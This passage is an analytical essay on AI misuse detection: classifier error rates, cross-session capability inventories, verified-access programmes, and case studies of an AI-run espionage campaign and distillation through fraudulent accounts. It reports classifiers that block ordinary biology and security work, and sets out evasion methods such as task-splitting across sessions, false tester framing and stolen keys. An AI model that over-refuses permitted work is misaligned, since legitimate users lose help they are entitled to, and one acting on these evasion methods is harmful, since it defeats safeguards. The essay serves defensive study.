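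With 64 people using Beam at once, Iris reduced the model's output by 0.6% when the probe ran on a fifth processor, added to the four that ran Beam. Because of the extra processor, output per processor fell by about 20%. When the probe shared the existing four, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

### How many flags are correct

The odds formula shows what these rates would mean in use. A harmful case is $0.931/0.05=18.6$ times as likely to get a flag as a harmless one. If 1 case in 10,000 is harmful, then

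$$\frac{1}{9{,}999}\times 18.6\approx\frac{1}{537}$$

About 1 flag in 540 would be correct. If 1 case in 100 is harmful, about 16% of flags would be correct. The calculation is only illustrative because it combines a share of chunks (93.1%) with a share of whole traces (5%). Alfano and colleagues also report both rates for whole traces in the test set, and using those gives almost the same answer.

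| Rates used | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Correct flags if 1 in 10,000 is harmful | Correct flags if 1 in 100 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline rates, in different units | 93.1% | 5% | 1 in 540 | 16% |
| Whole traces | 94.1% | 5.44% | 1 in 580 | 15% |
| Whole traces, stricter threshold | 80.2% | 0.98% | 1 in 120 | 45% |
| Harmful traces and ordinary coding sessions | 94.1% | 0.56% | 1 in 60 | 63% |

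The last row combines two sets of data, so it too is only illustrative, but it shows how much the answer depends on what harmless users do. Alfano and colleagues deliberately included harmless traces that are hard to tell from harmful ones, whereas most users of a general AI service never do anything that resembles a cyberattack. A provider that serves mainly security firms would face many more borderline cases than a general service.

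Results also depend on where the test data come from. At the same threshold, Iris flagged 2.48% of harmless traces from the automated system and 6.93% of those from deployment. It also caught a slightly smaller share of the harmful traces from deployment, so the likelihood ratio fell from about 39 to 13. A provider that tested its classifier only on artificial conversations could expect its flags to be three times as informative as they are in deployment. Bank regulators had a similar difficulty with inventory turnover.

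Using two stages helps when harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, including all the harmful exchanges. Then 1 in 550 of the exchanges that reach the second classifier is harmful. The second classifier adds less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a language-model classifier were less closely correlated than those of two language-model classifiers, which is a good reason to pair a probe with a language-model classifier.

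Even when the refusal rate is very low, many refusals can be wrong. At Anthropic's rate of 0.05%, the system refuses 5 queries in every 10,000. If 1 query in 10,000 sought help with a weapon and the system caught every one, four out of five refusals would be wrong. Nobody outside the company knows the true share of queries that seek such help, and the company can only estimate it from what its monitoring finds.

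### What the labels mean

All these rates measure how well a classifier matches the labels someone assigned. If the labels identify dangerous content rather than the user's purpose, a classifier can match every label and still block thousands of people with innocent purposes.

Anthropic's labels mostly describe content. In July 2026, Anthropic listed categories for low-risk dual-use and benign cybersecurity work, alongside the prohibited and high-risk dual-use categories discussed earlier. Prohibited work helps attackers much more than defenders, though Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of it. Anthropic says that whether high-risk dual-use work, such as penetration testing, is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. But it set Fable 5's classifiers to block the whole category because it did not yet have good enough controls to limit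 access to people it could trust.

When such a classifier blocks an authorised tester, it is working as Anthropic designed it to. The tester would call the block a false positive, but Anthropic would count it as a success in its statistics. A false positive rate based on content labels therefore understates how often the classifier blocks people with legitimate purposes.

Some content labels are generalisations about purpose. Fable 5.1 lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is what programmers write, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which are what companies usually sell. Anthropic's reason is that searching compiled programs is more often an attacker's technique, since a defender usually has the source code. This is close to Linder and colleagues' proposal to consider how often legitimate users make a given request. The rule is sensible on average, but it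 can also block a hospital that wants to check software it has bought.

Reflection AI tried harder to take purpose into account. When its researchers designed scenarios for the automated system, they treated dual-use techniques such as network scanning as harmful only if the aim was malicious. They knew the aim in each scenario because they had chosen it, but nobody knew the aims behind the deployment traces. In both cases, a language model labeled each chunk by reading the conversation up to that point and answering a fixed series of questions about the company's cyber policy. Under the text monitors' version of that policy, "exercise framing is not a blanket exception", so a user could not make a request acceptable simply by calling it a test.

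The labelling model left a chunk unlabelled if its uncertain answers led to conflicting verdicts. This happened to only 99 of about 117,000 chunks of requests and assistance in the test data. That is surprisingly few, because the same command can be used in a security test or a theft. Either the policy settles most doubtful cases by their content, or the model gave more definite answers about purpose than the text could justify.

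The labels also contain mistakes. Iris flagged 21.0% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful traces, but only 0.80% of chunks in wholly harmless traces. When the researchers read some of the flagged chunks from harmful traces, many appeared to be harmful. Iris's actual false positive rate may therefore be lower than reported. But this check could only find errors that made Iris look worse than it was. To find errors that made it look better, someone would have to read the chunks that Iris and the labelling model both judged harmful.

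In both systems, the company writes the policy and a language model applies it to the data. Banks similarly set the limits that define their own compliance, although an examiner can at least ask to see how a bank arrived at them.

### Legitimate work that the classifiers blocked

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, a classifier blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published that August, says the company did this knowingly because it feared the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. The classifier stopped people who wanted to understand their symptoms or interpret a lab result. Anthropic then rewrote the rules with advice from internal and external experts and retrained the classifier, which cut the biology requests it diverted by about 85%.

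Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. If it did, most of the requests that the old classifier diverted must have been harmless by the company's revised standard. The update did little for professional biologists, because the new classifier still blocked work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

There is less evidence about security work. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5's safeguards had diverted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic lists incident response as benign. This was one expert's initial testing, but it fits Anthropic's description of its "safety margin", the probably harmless requests it chooses to block so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than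 for any earlier model.

Any of these screens can be evaded with enough effort, and closing one gap can cause more wrongful refusals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a classifier the company added after Amazon researchers reported a way around the model's safeguards. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. The benefit was probably small, because Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the one that receives blocked requests, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

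By September, Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5 had, though still more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Anthropic measured this on a sample of cybersecurity traffic from older models, using a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. The comparison between models is useful, but it again depends on what a language model classifies as defensive.

Refusal rates also depend on whether they are measured per query or per session. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said its safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session rate near 5% can reflect a much lower rate per query. If each query independently had a 0.05% chance of a flag, a session of 100 queries would have a 4.9% chance of at least one. Even when refusals are rare per query, someone who uses an agent all day can encounter one every few weeks, and a security professional will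 encounter one much sooner.

### What happens after a flag

A provider can refuse a flagged request, cut off the reply or pass the exchange to a further check. When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, the user is notified and the request goes to a less capable model. In June that model was Claude Opus 4.8, and by August biology requests went to Opus 5. The user still gets an answer, so a false positive does less damage than it would if the request were refused.

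At odds of 1 to 537, blocking is worthwhile only if missing a harmful request is more than 537 times as bad as diverting a harmless one. That is easy to believe of a request that could help someone make a biological weapon, especially if a wrongly diverted user gets a slightly worse answer about blood tests. It is much harder to believe of a request to find a flaw that other models can find anyway. A provider should therefore set different thresholds for different harms.

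Users also need to know when a classifier has blocked their request. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi recounts that Anthropic at first made one set of safeguards invisible. They limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models, and the company expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic soon announced that users would instead see when a request went to the weaker model and that the API would return a reason. A reason lets an honest user rephrase the request, complain or apply for an exemption, but an intruder can also use it to work out what the classifier looks for.

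## Monitoring AI use across sessions and accounts

A classifier that scores one exchange at a time can't find a harm that no single exchange contains. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes a studio that ran more than twenty dating apps. The studio advertised its service as fully human, but Claude was writing as over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange showed the deception or the charges for messages.

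An AI provider, like a bank supervisor comparing desks A and B, can learn more from many requests than from one, but only if it knows which requests belong together.

### What a provider can see over time

Some signals suggest that several accounts have the same owner, and others suggest what the owner is doing. All of them have harmless explanations.

| Signal | Why it may be suspicious | A harmless explanation |
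|---|---|---|
| Volume | More requests than a person could type | A company's automated software |
| Timing | Many accounts start and stop together | Scheduled jobs, or staff with the same working hours |
| Repetition | Thousands of nearly identical prompts | A product that sends the same instructions for each customer |
| Payment details | Many accounts use one card | An employer paying for its staff |
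| Shared infrastructure | Many accounts connect from the same internet addresses | An office network |
| Results assembled | Pieces that together make a working attack | An authorised security test |

A company that builds a product on an AI model could easily produce the first five signals at once, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence. The last signal is closer to the harm, but penetration testers and intruders both produce it.

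### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave the jobs to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The software kept track of the whole attack, so the instances were not given the wider plan. Most of the tools were standard open-source programs that penetration testers also use.

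According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at times making several requests a second. The operators also entered far more data than they got back as text, which suggested that Claude was sorting through stolen files rather than explaining techniques to a person.

The speed shows only that the operators had automated the work, which honest testers also do. Actions after a break-in are better evidence of purpose. In one example, Claude created a hidden account for later access, downloaded a database and graded its contents by their intelligence value. A tester may need to prove that an intruder could reach the data, but has little reason to grade it that way. The thirty targets could have been clients of a busy security firm, but such a firm could have shown their permission.

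Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 but did not disclose when it had begun, so outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed. Anthropic concedes that the false story worked long enough for the operators to launch their attacks. After detecting the campaign, it spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them, and warning the affected organisations and the authorities.

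Ten days is much longer than the attacks took. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to extract and sort a database. The human operators spent no more than twenty minutes on either task. A detector that needs a day's worth of activity would therefore often be too late to prevent a theft, although it could still prevent later ones.

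Afterwards, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It published no logs or technical indicators with its report, so readers have to trust the company on the attribution to China. Its admission that its safeguards failed several times is easier to believe, because it had no obvious reason to invent that.

### Distillation through thousands of accounts

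Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. They object when a rival distils their models without permission, but the text of a request rarely shows who will train on the answer.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Much of the evidence was metadata, the information that accompanies the text of a request.

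| Company | Exchanges | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, metadata that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, shared infrastructure, timing that fitted its public product plans |

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a programmer working with an AI agent can easily reach. A limit on each account's usage would therefore have missed many of these accounts or caught many honest customers. The prompts could also look ordinary, and a typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow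 skill.

Shared cards and synchronised traffic are good evidence that one organisation controls the accounts, but they don't show its purpose. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. That is better evidence of purpose, but ordinary customers also switch to better models, so the metadata that pointed to a rival's own staff is probably the strongest evidence.

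Anthropic could ban the accounts without having to prove their purpose, because it doesn't sell access to Claude in China and false accounts break its terms whatever their owners do with the answers. Similarly, the Federal Reserve fined Deutsche Bank for its procedures without having to prove a prohibited trade.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Babu's Reuters story, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. TechInformed, a trade publication, had also seen no public response from them when it reported the accusations. Fortune (2026) described the dispute as one over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

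In July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build its new model, Kimi K3, researchers objected that there was no evidence for the claim (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the claim, but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET). In September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique, according to Chinese state media (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

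The ministry is right that the technique is common, but that doesn't answer the accusation about false accounts. Anthropic competes with the companies it named and supports limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in people believing the accusation. It says industry partners corroborated some of its findings, but it has not published the metadata.

By September the campaigns had grown. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At their peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 each, which is fairly easy to notice.

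Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of something much harder to detect. It says the company secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept some of the exchanges for training. It used 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. The requests came from real customers, so their content would have looked like ordinary use, and only the links between the accounts could reveal the scheme.

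Anthropic accused DeepSeek of the same practice. Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek did not reply to an enquiry sent outside office hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese article that relays Bloomberg's reporting.

Links between accounts can also be misleading, since two accounts that share an internet address may belong to different organisations with different aims. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because all three bought access through the same intermediaries.

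### An inventory of what each user has obtained

In *Magnet* (2026), Natalie Isak and Matthew Dressman propose a detector that ignores the user's explanations and records only what the user has obtained. They first measured how much an attacker gains by dividing up a task. The tasks were making a phishing kit (a fake login page and an email that lures people to it) and assembling an incendiary device. Isak and Dressman split each task into parts, gave innocent-sounding reasons for them, and tested nine models, with twenty runs for each combination of model, task and method.

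When all the parts were in one prompt, the attack succeeded in 18.7% of runs. Sending the parts one at a time in a single conversation raised this to 26%, and using a new session for each part raised it to 37.4%. For two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, splitting the task made little difference. A run counted as a success if the user obtained at least half the items on a checklist, which is a lenient threshold because half a phishing kit may not work.

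The detector, Magnet, starts with a list of capabilities written by experts, who also specify which of them each kind of attack requires. For every session, a language model reads Claude's or another assistant's outputs, without the user's messages, and marks each capability as present or absent. Magnet then combines the sessions:

$$V=v_1\lor v_2\lor\dots\lor v_m$$

Here $v_j$ is the list of marks for session $j$, and $\lor$ means "or", so a capability is in the inventory $V$ if it appeared in any session. If $R_k$ is the set of capabilities that attack $k$ requires, Magnet flags the user when

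$$\frac{|V\cap R_k|}{|R_k|}\ge\tau$$

for at least one attack. The provider chooses the fraction $\tau$. In this invented example, a phishing attack requires four components and $\tau$ is three quarters.

| Session | Login form | Email template | Email-sending code | Hosting instructions | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | no | 1 of 4 |
| 2 | no | no | no | no | 1 of 4 |
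| 3 | yes | no | yes | no | 2 of 4 |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no | 3 of 4 |

Magnet flags this user after the fourth session. The second login form adds nothing to the evidence, and the unrelated second session doesn't weaken it. An investigator can see exactly why the user crossed the threshold, which is harder with a single suspicion score.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One detector judged each session separately, and the other selected the twenty most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judged them together. The harmless scenarios came from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and from attacks that had failed.

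They gave no false positive rates, but every percentage they reported is consistent with an even split into 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios, so the table assumes that split. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless scenarios flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 (44.6%) | 3 (1.8%) | 61.0% |
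| Twenty most suspicious messages | 121 (72.0%) | 7 (4.2%) | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 126 (75.0%) | 6 (3.6%) | 84.0% |

Looking across sessions clearly helps, since both detectors that did so caught far more attacks. The evidence that Magnet's inventory works better than the selection of messages is weak, because the inventory caught only five more attacks, which could easily be chance.

A second test repeated the messages from one session up to 25 times, to see whether an attacker could crowd out the other evidence. At 25 repetitions, the message selector's detection rate had fallen from 59% to 43%, and Magnet's from 73% to 66%. But at 15 repetitions, the selector's rate was higher than Magnet's, 71% to 62%. Repeated messages cannot remove anything from Magnet's inventory, so the changes in its detection rate probably come from inconsistent readings by the language model. Differences of several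 points in this test therefore don't mean much.

A flag from Magnet is no stronger evidence of an attack than a flag from the detector that judges sessions separately. On these figures, Magnet's likelihood ratio is 21 and the other detector's is 25, though both estimates are based on only a few false positives. If 1 user in 10,000 is an attacker, about 1 in 480 of Magnet's flags would be correct. Linking sessions finds attacks that would otherwise be missed, but investigators still need to check the flags.

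The false positive rate could also be much higher for people who use a model for years, because nothing ever leaves the inventory. Suppose each session of an ordinary web developer has a 1% chance of producing each of the four phishing components, all of which have innocent uses. If these chances are independent, the probability that the developer has all four after $n$ sessions is

$$\left(1-0.99^n\right)^4$$

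| Sessions | Chance of a complete inventory |
|---|---|
| 10 | less than 0.01% |
| 50 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 500 | 97% |

A provider could delete old entries from the inventory, but it would then miss slower attacks. It could also require that the pieces fit together, for instance that the email links to the login page, but Magnet's yes-or-no marks don't record whether they do.

Isak and Dressman acknowledge several other limits. They tested only two kinds of harm, and Magnet can find only attacks that an expert has already broken down into parts. They also assumed that an attacker uses a single account and doesn't adapt to the detector.

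### Capability in place of intent

Isak and Dressman argue that a provider should ask whether a user has collected the components of something harmful, instead of whether the user means harm. This makes lying less useful, because a user can easily invent a reason for a request but can't get a working login page without the model producing one. If a similar inventory of components had covered the espionage campaign, the operators' story about defensive testing would not have changed its contents.

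But a tester whom a company hires to see whether its staff fall for phishing needs the same tools as a criminal. The test data include no such testers. They include failed attackers, who are labeled harmless because they obtained too little. By that standard, a successful tester would be labeled an attacker. Magnet's false positive rate therefore doesn't measure how often it would flag legitimate testers, the group for whom purpose matters most.

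Suppose a provider has 100,000 users, of whom 10 are criminals building phishing kits and 90 are authorised testers doing the same. A detector flags 75% of both groups and 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags about 175 users, of whom about 4% are criminals. If the provider improves the detector until it flags no one outside the two groups, that share rises to 10%. Measuring capability more accurately can't raise it further, because there are nine testers for every criminal and their inventories look the same.

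So measuring capability moves the purpose problem to a later stage. The provider has to find out which of 75 people have permission, rather than guess the purpose of every request from 100,000 people. It can check their identity or ask them for evidence such as a client's contract. This is much easier, but it only works if the provider can rely on the answers.

For some capabilities, the provider may not need to ask users about their purpose. Few people have a good reason to assemble an incendiary device with a chatbot's help, so an inventory that contains all the parts is by itself strong evidence of a prohibited purpose. The approach is weakest in fields such as security testing and biology, where many professionals need all the parts for their work.

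In a case Anthropic encountered in 2026, a researcher outside the US exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The work could help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early, or help someone create one. Despite this long record and information about the researcher's institution, Anthropic did not assert that the researcher meant harm. It banned the scientists in this and similar cases, who had evaded its regional restrictions. It concluded that nobody can reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work.

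A user may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so their honest answers about its purpose would have misled an investigator.

### What linked records reveal about people

To find an attack that someone has spread over several months, a provider has to keep records of use over those months and link them to a person. A year of questions about rashes, debts and job applications can reveal an illness, a financial crisis and a plan to leave an employer, even though any single question reveals little. Because misuse is rare, most of the people in these records will never have done anything wrong.

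Linking accounts involves more personal information. Isak and Dressman suggest that future detectors could use payment methods, internet addresses or device fingerprints (characteristics that identify a particular computer). These would be harder than a username for attackers to change, but also for people who keep separate work and private accounts.

The distillation investigations show how much a provider can see. According to Anthropic, the requests that Moonshot forwarded included one user's analysis of camera footage of a single targeted person. Another user, an engineer, revealed internal code and working login details from several Chinese companies. Requests from Xiaomi contained the names, contact details and other sensitive data of hundreds of people. If Anthropic's account is right, Moonshot and Xiaomi were responsible for exposing these people. But Anthropic's investigators then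 examined some of the data and the company published descriptions of it, although none of these people had chosen to deal with Anthropic.

Investigators sometimes need that kind of access to help people. In the espionage case, Anthropic could warn the organisations under attack only because it had identified them.

A provider could limit the intrusion by keeping only Magnet's inventory and deleting the conversations, since a few dozen yes-or-no marks reveal far less than a year of text. But neither the provider nor the user could later check whether the language model had marked a session correctly. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the text only once an inventory gets close to the threshold, so that the provider could still delete most people's conversations quickly.

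### Deleted records and shared accounts

Some customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. Law firms and hospitals, for example, can have good reasons to want it. A classifier can still block an exchange as it happens, but investigators can't compare it with earlier ones.

In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform sent their requests through a zero-retention service, which hid the content. But the platform's developers also used Claude outside that service to help them build the platform. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the operator returned within days, and the scientists continued to reach Claude through companies with zero retention.

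Short retention periods create a milder version of the same gap. If an attack has five components, the user obtains one every ten days, and the provider deletes its records after thirty days, investigators will never see more than three or four components at once. Keeping only the inventory for longer would close much of this gap, though customers who chose zero retention might reasonably consider even that a breach of the promise.

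Resellers cause a different problem, because many people may share one account. Anthropic traced one account to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus. If Magnet treated the reseller as one user, it would combine everyone's results. In the earlier example, a web developer with 50 sessions has a 2.4% chance of a complete phishing inventory. Twelve such developers behind one account have 600 sessions, and the chance that the account has a complete inventory rises to 99%, even if no single developer has one.

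The opposite error occurs when one person uses many accounts. If someone spreads five components across five accounts, each account appears to hold only a small inventory. Linking accounts by payment card or internet address would show that they belong to the same person, but it would also merge colleagues who share an office network, which can cause false alarms. Stricter criteria for linking accounts would reduce those false alarms but miss more real attackers.

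Stolen API keys make the records even less reliable. An API key is a secret code that identifies a customer's software to the provider. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media organisations for a month using only stolen keys, and mixed the requests with those of the keys' owners. An inventory tied to such a key would list the attack tools under the key owner's name. A provider should therefore check whether the account's owner sent the requests before banning the account, since a ban could cut off a hospital or newspaper whose key was stolen.

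## Verified users and withheld capabilities

Monitoring can leave an AI provider with a list of users who have everything they need for an attack, though many are honest security testers. The provider could avoid much of this problem by verifying users before giving them attack tools, or by building a model that is worse at making those tools. Lawmakers can likewise avoid asking why a bank trades by keeping trading out of deposit-taking banks altogether.

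### Access by application

Under verified access, a provider checks users' identity or profession and gives them capabilities it withholds from the public. OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could join by submitting a photo of a government-issued ID (Willison 2026). OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the risk of a cyber capability depends on the user as well as the model.

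OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives two examples of what verification changed. The first request was for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. GPT-5.5 refused an ordinary user but wrote the exploit for a verified one. The second request was to run the exploit on a live website, and GPT-5.5 refused the verified user too. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, wrote software to attack the site and tested it on a practice server. The request named a web address but included no evidence that the site's owner had agreed.

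OpenAI now offers two tiers of access, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three.

| Tier | Who may apply | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised security testing, advanced vulnerability research |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
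| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |

A verified user's access tier can matter more than verification itself. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed the test, and Blue access is meant for simpler defensive work.

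Both companies allow verified users to work only on systems they own or have permission to test. Anthropic also prohibits some acts in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, so it doesn't need to know the user's purpose in those cases.

Both companies still monitor verified users. Anthropic keeps their data by default, and its staff can review conversations that its automated systems flag. However, an organisation already exempt from data retention can stay exempt for internal work, so some users with the most powerful tools may leave the fewest records. Anthropic plans to fill this gap with automated checks on records that customers store themselves. OpenAI requires a similar-sounding arrangement, Private Safety Processing, before a project with zero data retention can use GPT-6 Cyber.

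### One model under two names

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anyone with a suitable paid plan can use Fable, which still passes many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Mythos is for vetted users, who apply through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Approval for cybersecurity doesn't relax the biology safeguards.

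Anthropic published scores for both versions on a test of scientific work with computers. Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. The safeguards therefore reduced performance for ordinary users only slightly on that test. For cybersecurity, Anthropic gives only Mythos's scores, so the published results don't show how much Fable's safeguards hinder defenders.

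The split lets Anthropic widen access without training another model. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), about 200 organisations could use an earlier Mythos model in June 2026, which the company had called too dangerous for the general public. By December individuals could apply too, though only for Defense Access. But Fable still has all of Mythos's abilities, so a user who evades its classifiers gets them without passing any check.

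### What a check can establish

An identity check gives the provider a name, and a business check connects that name to an employer. The provider can then ban the person as well as the account, and a victim has someone to sue. OpenAI's *Solicită acces la Trusted Access for Cyber*, a Romanian version of its application form, makes the customer responsible for all activity on its approved credentials. If a third party has a claim against OpenAI because the customer broke the contract terms, the customer must pay, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. These terms give an employer a strong reason to supervise its staff, although a small firm could never pay for the damage from a major attack.

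Verifying a user doesn't show why they make a particular request. Desks A and B are both at banks that supervisors know well, but that doesn't tell the supervisors which desk is betting. Likewise, a verified tester can attack a company that never hired them. In-house red teams attack their own employer's systems to find weaknesses. Anthropic asks them to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but this is a promise about future tests. A small testing firm can submit a redacted contract or report from the past year, but this proves only that one client once gave permission.

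An AI provider could directly check whether a user has permission to attack a live website. Organisations that issue website security certificates often ask applicants to prove they control a site by placing a code on it. An AI provider could require the same before its model attacks a site. This would not help when a tester develops an exploit on their own computer, because the exploit would work just as well on somebody else's.

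Verification also can't prevent an approved employee from turning dishonest, or a thief from stealing an approved account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 9,000 honest testers and 1,000 criminals want help with exploits. The provider's check passes 60% of the testers and 2% of the criminals:

- The provider approves 5,400 testers and 20 criminals, so the share of criminals falls from 10% to about 0.4%.
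- Over the next year, thieves or dishonest employees misuse 0.5% of the testers' accounts, which is 27 accounts.
- The provider has turned away 3,600 honest testers.

The identity check has worked very well against criminals who apply. But most of the remaining misuse comes from accounts that deserved approval, and a stricter check would not prevent it.

Anthropic tries to limit both risks. Organisations that apply for Red Team Access must attest that they do background checks, and only members of the team named in the application may use it. Background checks help somewhat, because they can reveal what employees have done before. Customers with Defense Access must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they can't use long-lived keys. The ban is sensible because a thief can do a lot in a week, and the attacks in the 2025 espionage campaign took only hours.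 OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key, which is much harder to steal from a distance than a password.

OpenAI acknowledges that its measures will not prevent all misuse. It still blocks some requests from approved users, including requests it considers too ambiguous, and it has to judge these requests by their content.

### Who gets left out

Independent researchers can't apply for the higher tiers at either company, although some make their living by finding vulnerabilities and proving that they are real. OpenAI says a few individuals may have Red access as an exception. The rest can get at most Blue access, which doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model.

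Small firms can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but larger firms are more likely to have the evidence it requires. A testing firm can be considered if it has a recognised accreditation, full membership of an international association of security teams, the authority to issue official vulnerability numbers, or recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. Without any of these, it must have been in business for at least a year, employ two testers with certificates in offensive security, and show recent work for a client. A tester who works alone or a firm founded six months ago can't meet all three conditions, but either could still qualify if the business has recent credit for discovering a vulnerability, which a good tester can earn without much money.

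A public record of past work seems to help with the lower tier too. AppSec Santa (2026), a small security newsletter, reports that Anthropic approved one researcher about three hours after its safeguards blocked them. It attributes the approval to the researcher's published work and named discoveries. If so, verification will be harder for beginners and for people whose clients insist on secrecy. This is weak evidence, because it is a single case from an earlier version of the programme.

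The companies exclude other people for reasons unrelated to their skill. OpenAI doesn't offer its programme in every region. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said the company considers whether someone could compel an applicant to share its access, and takes more care with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Those customers might use a defensive tool for an attack, so Anthropic considers more than the applicant's own purpose.

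Mistakes can shut out qualified people as well. OpenAI removed access from some individual accounts because of a technical error in its verification process, and told those users to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. By contrast, a regulator that rebuts a bank's presumption of compliance must give its reasons in writing. OpenAI has said it wants to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access, and giving a written reason for each rejection would help it do that.

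Neither company's programme documents give a rejection rate, so outsiders can't tell how many honest defenders the companies turn away. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models. Verification is supposed to solve that problem, but the report doesn't measure how well it does.

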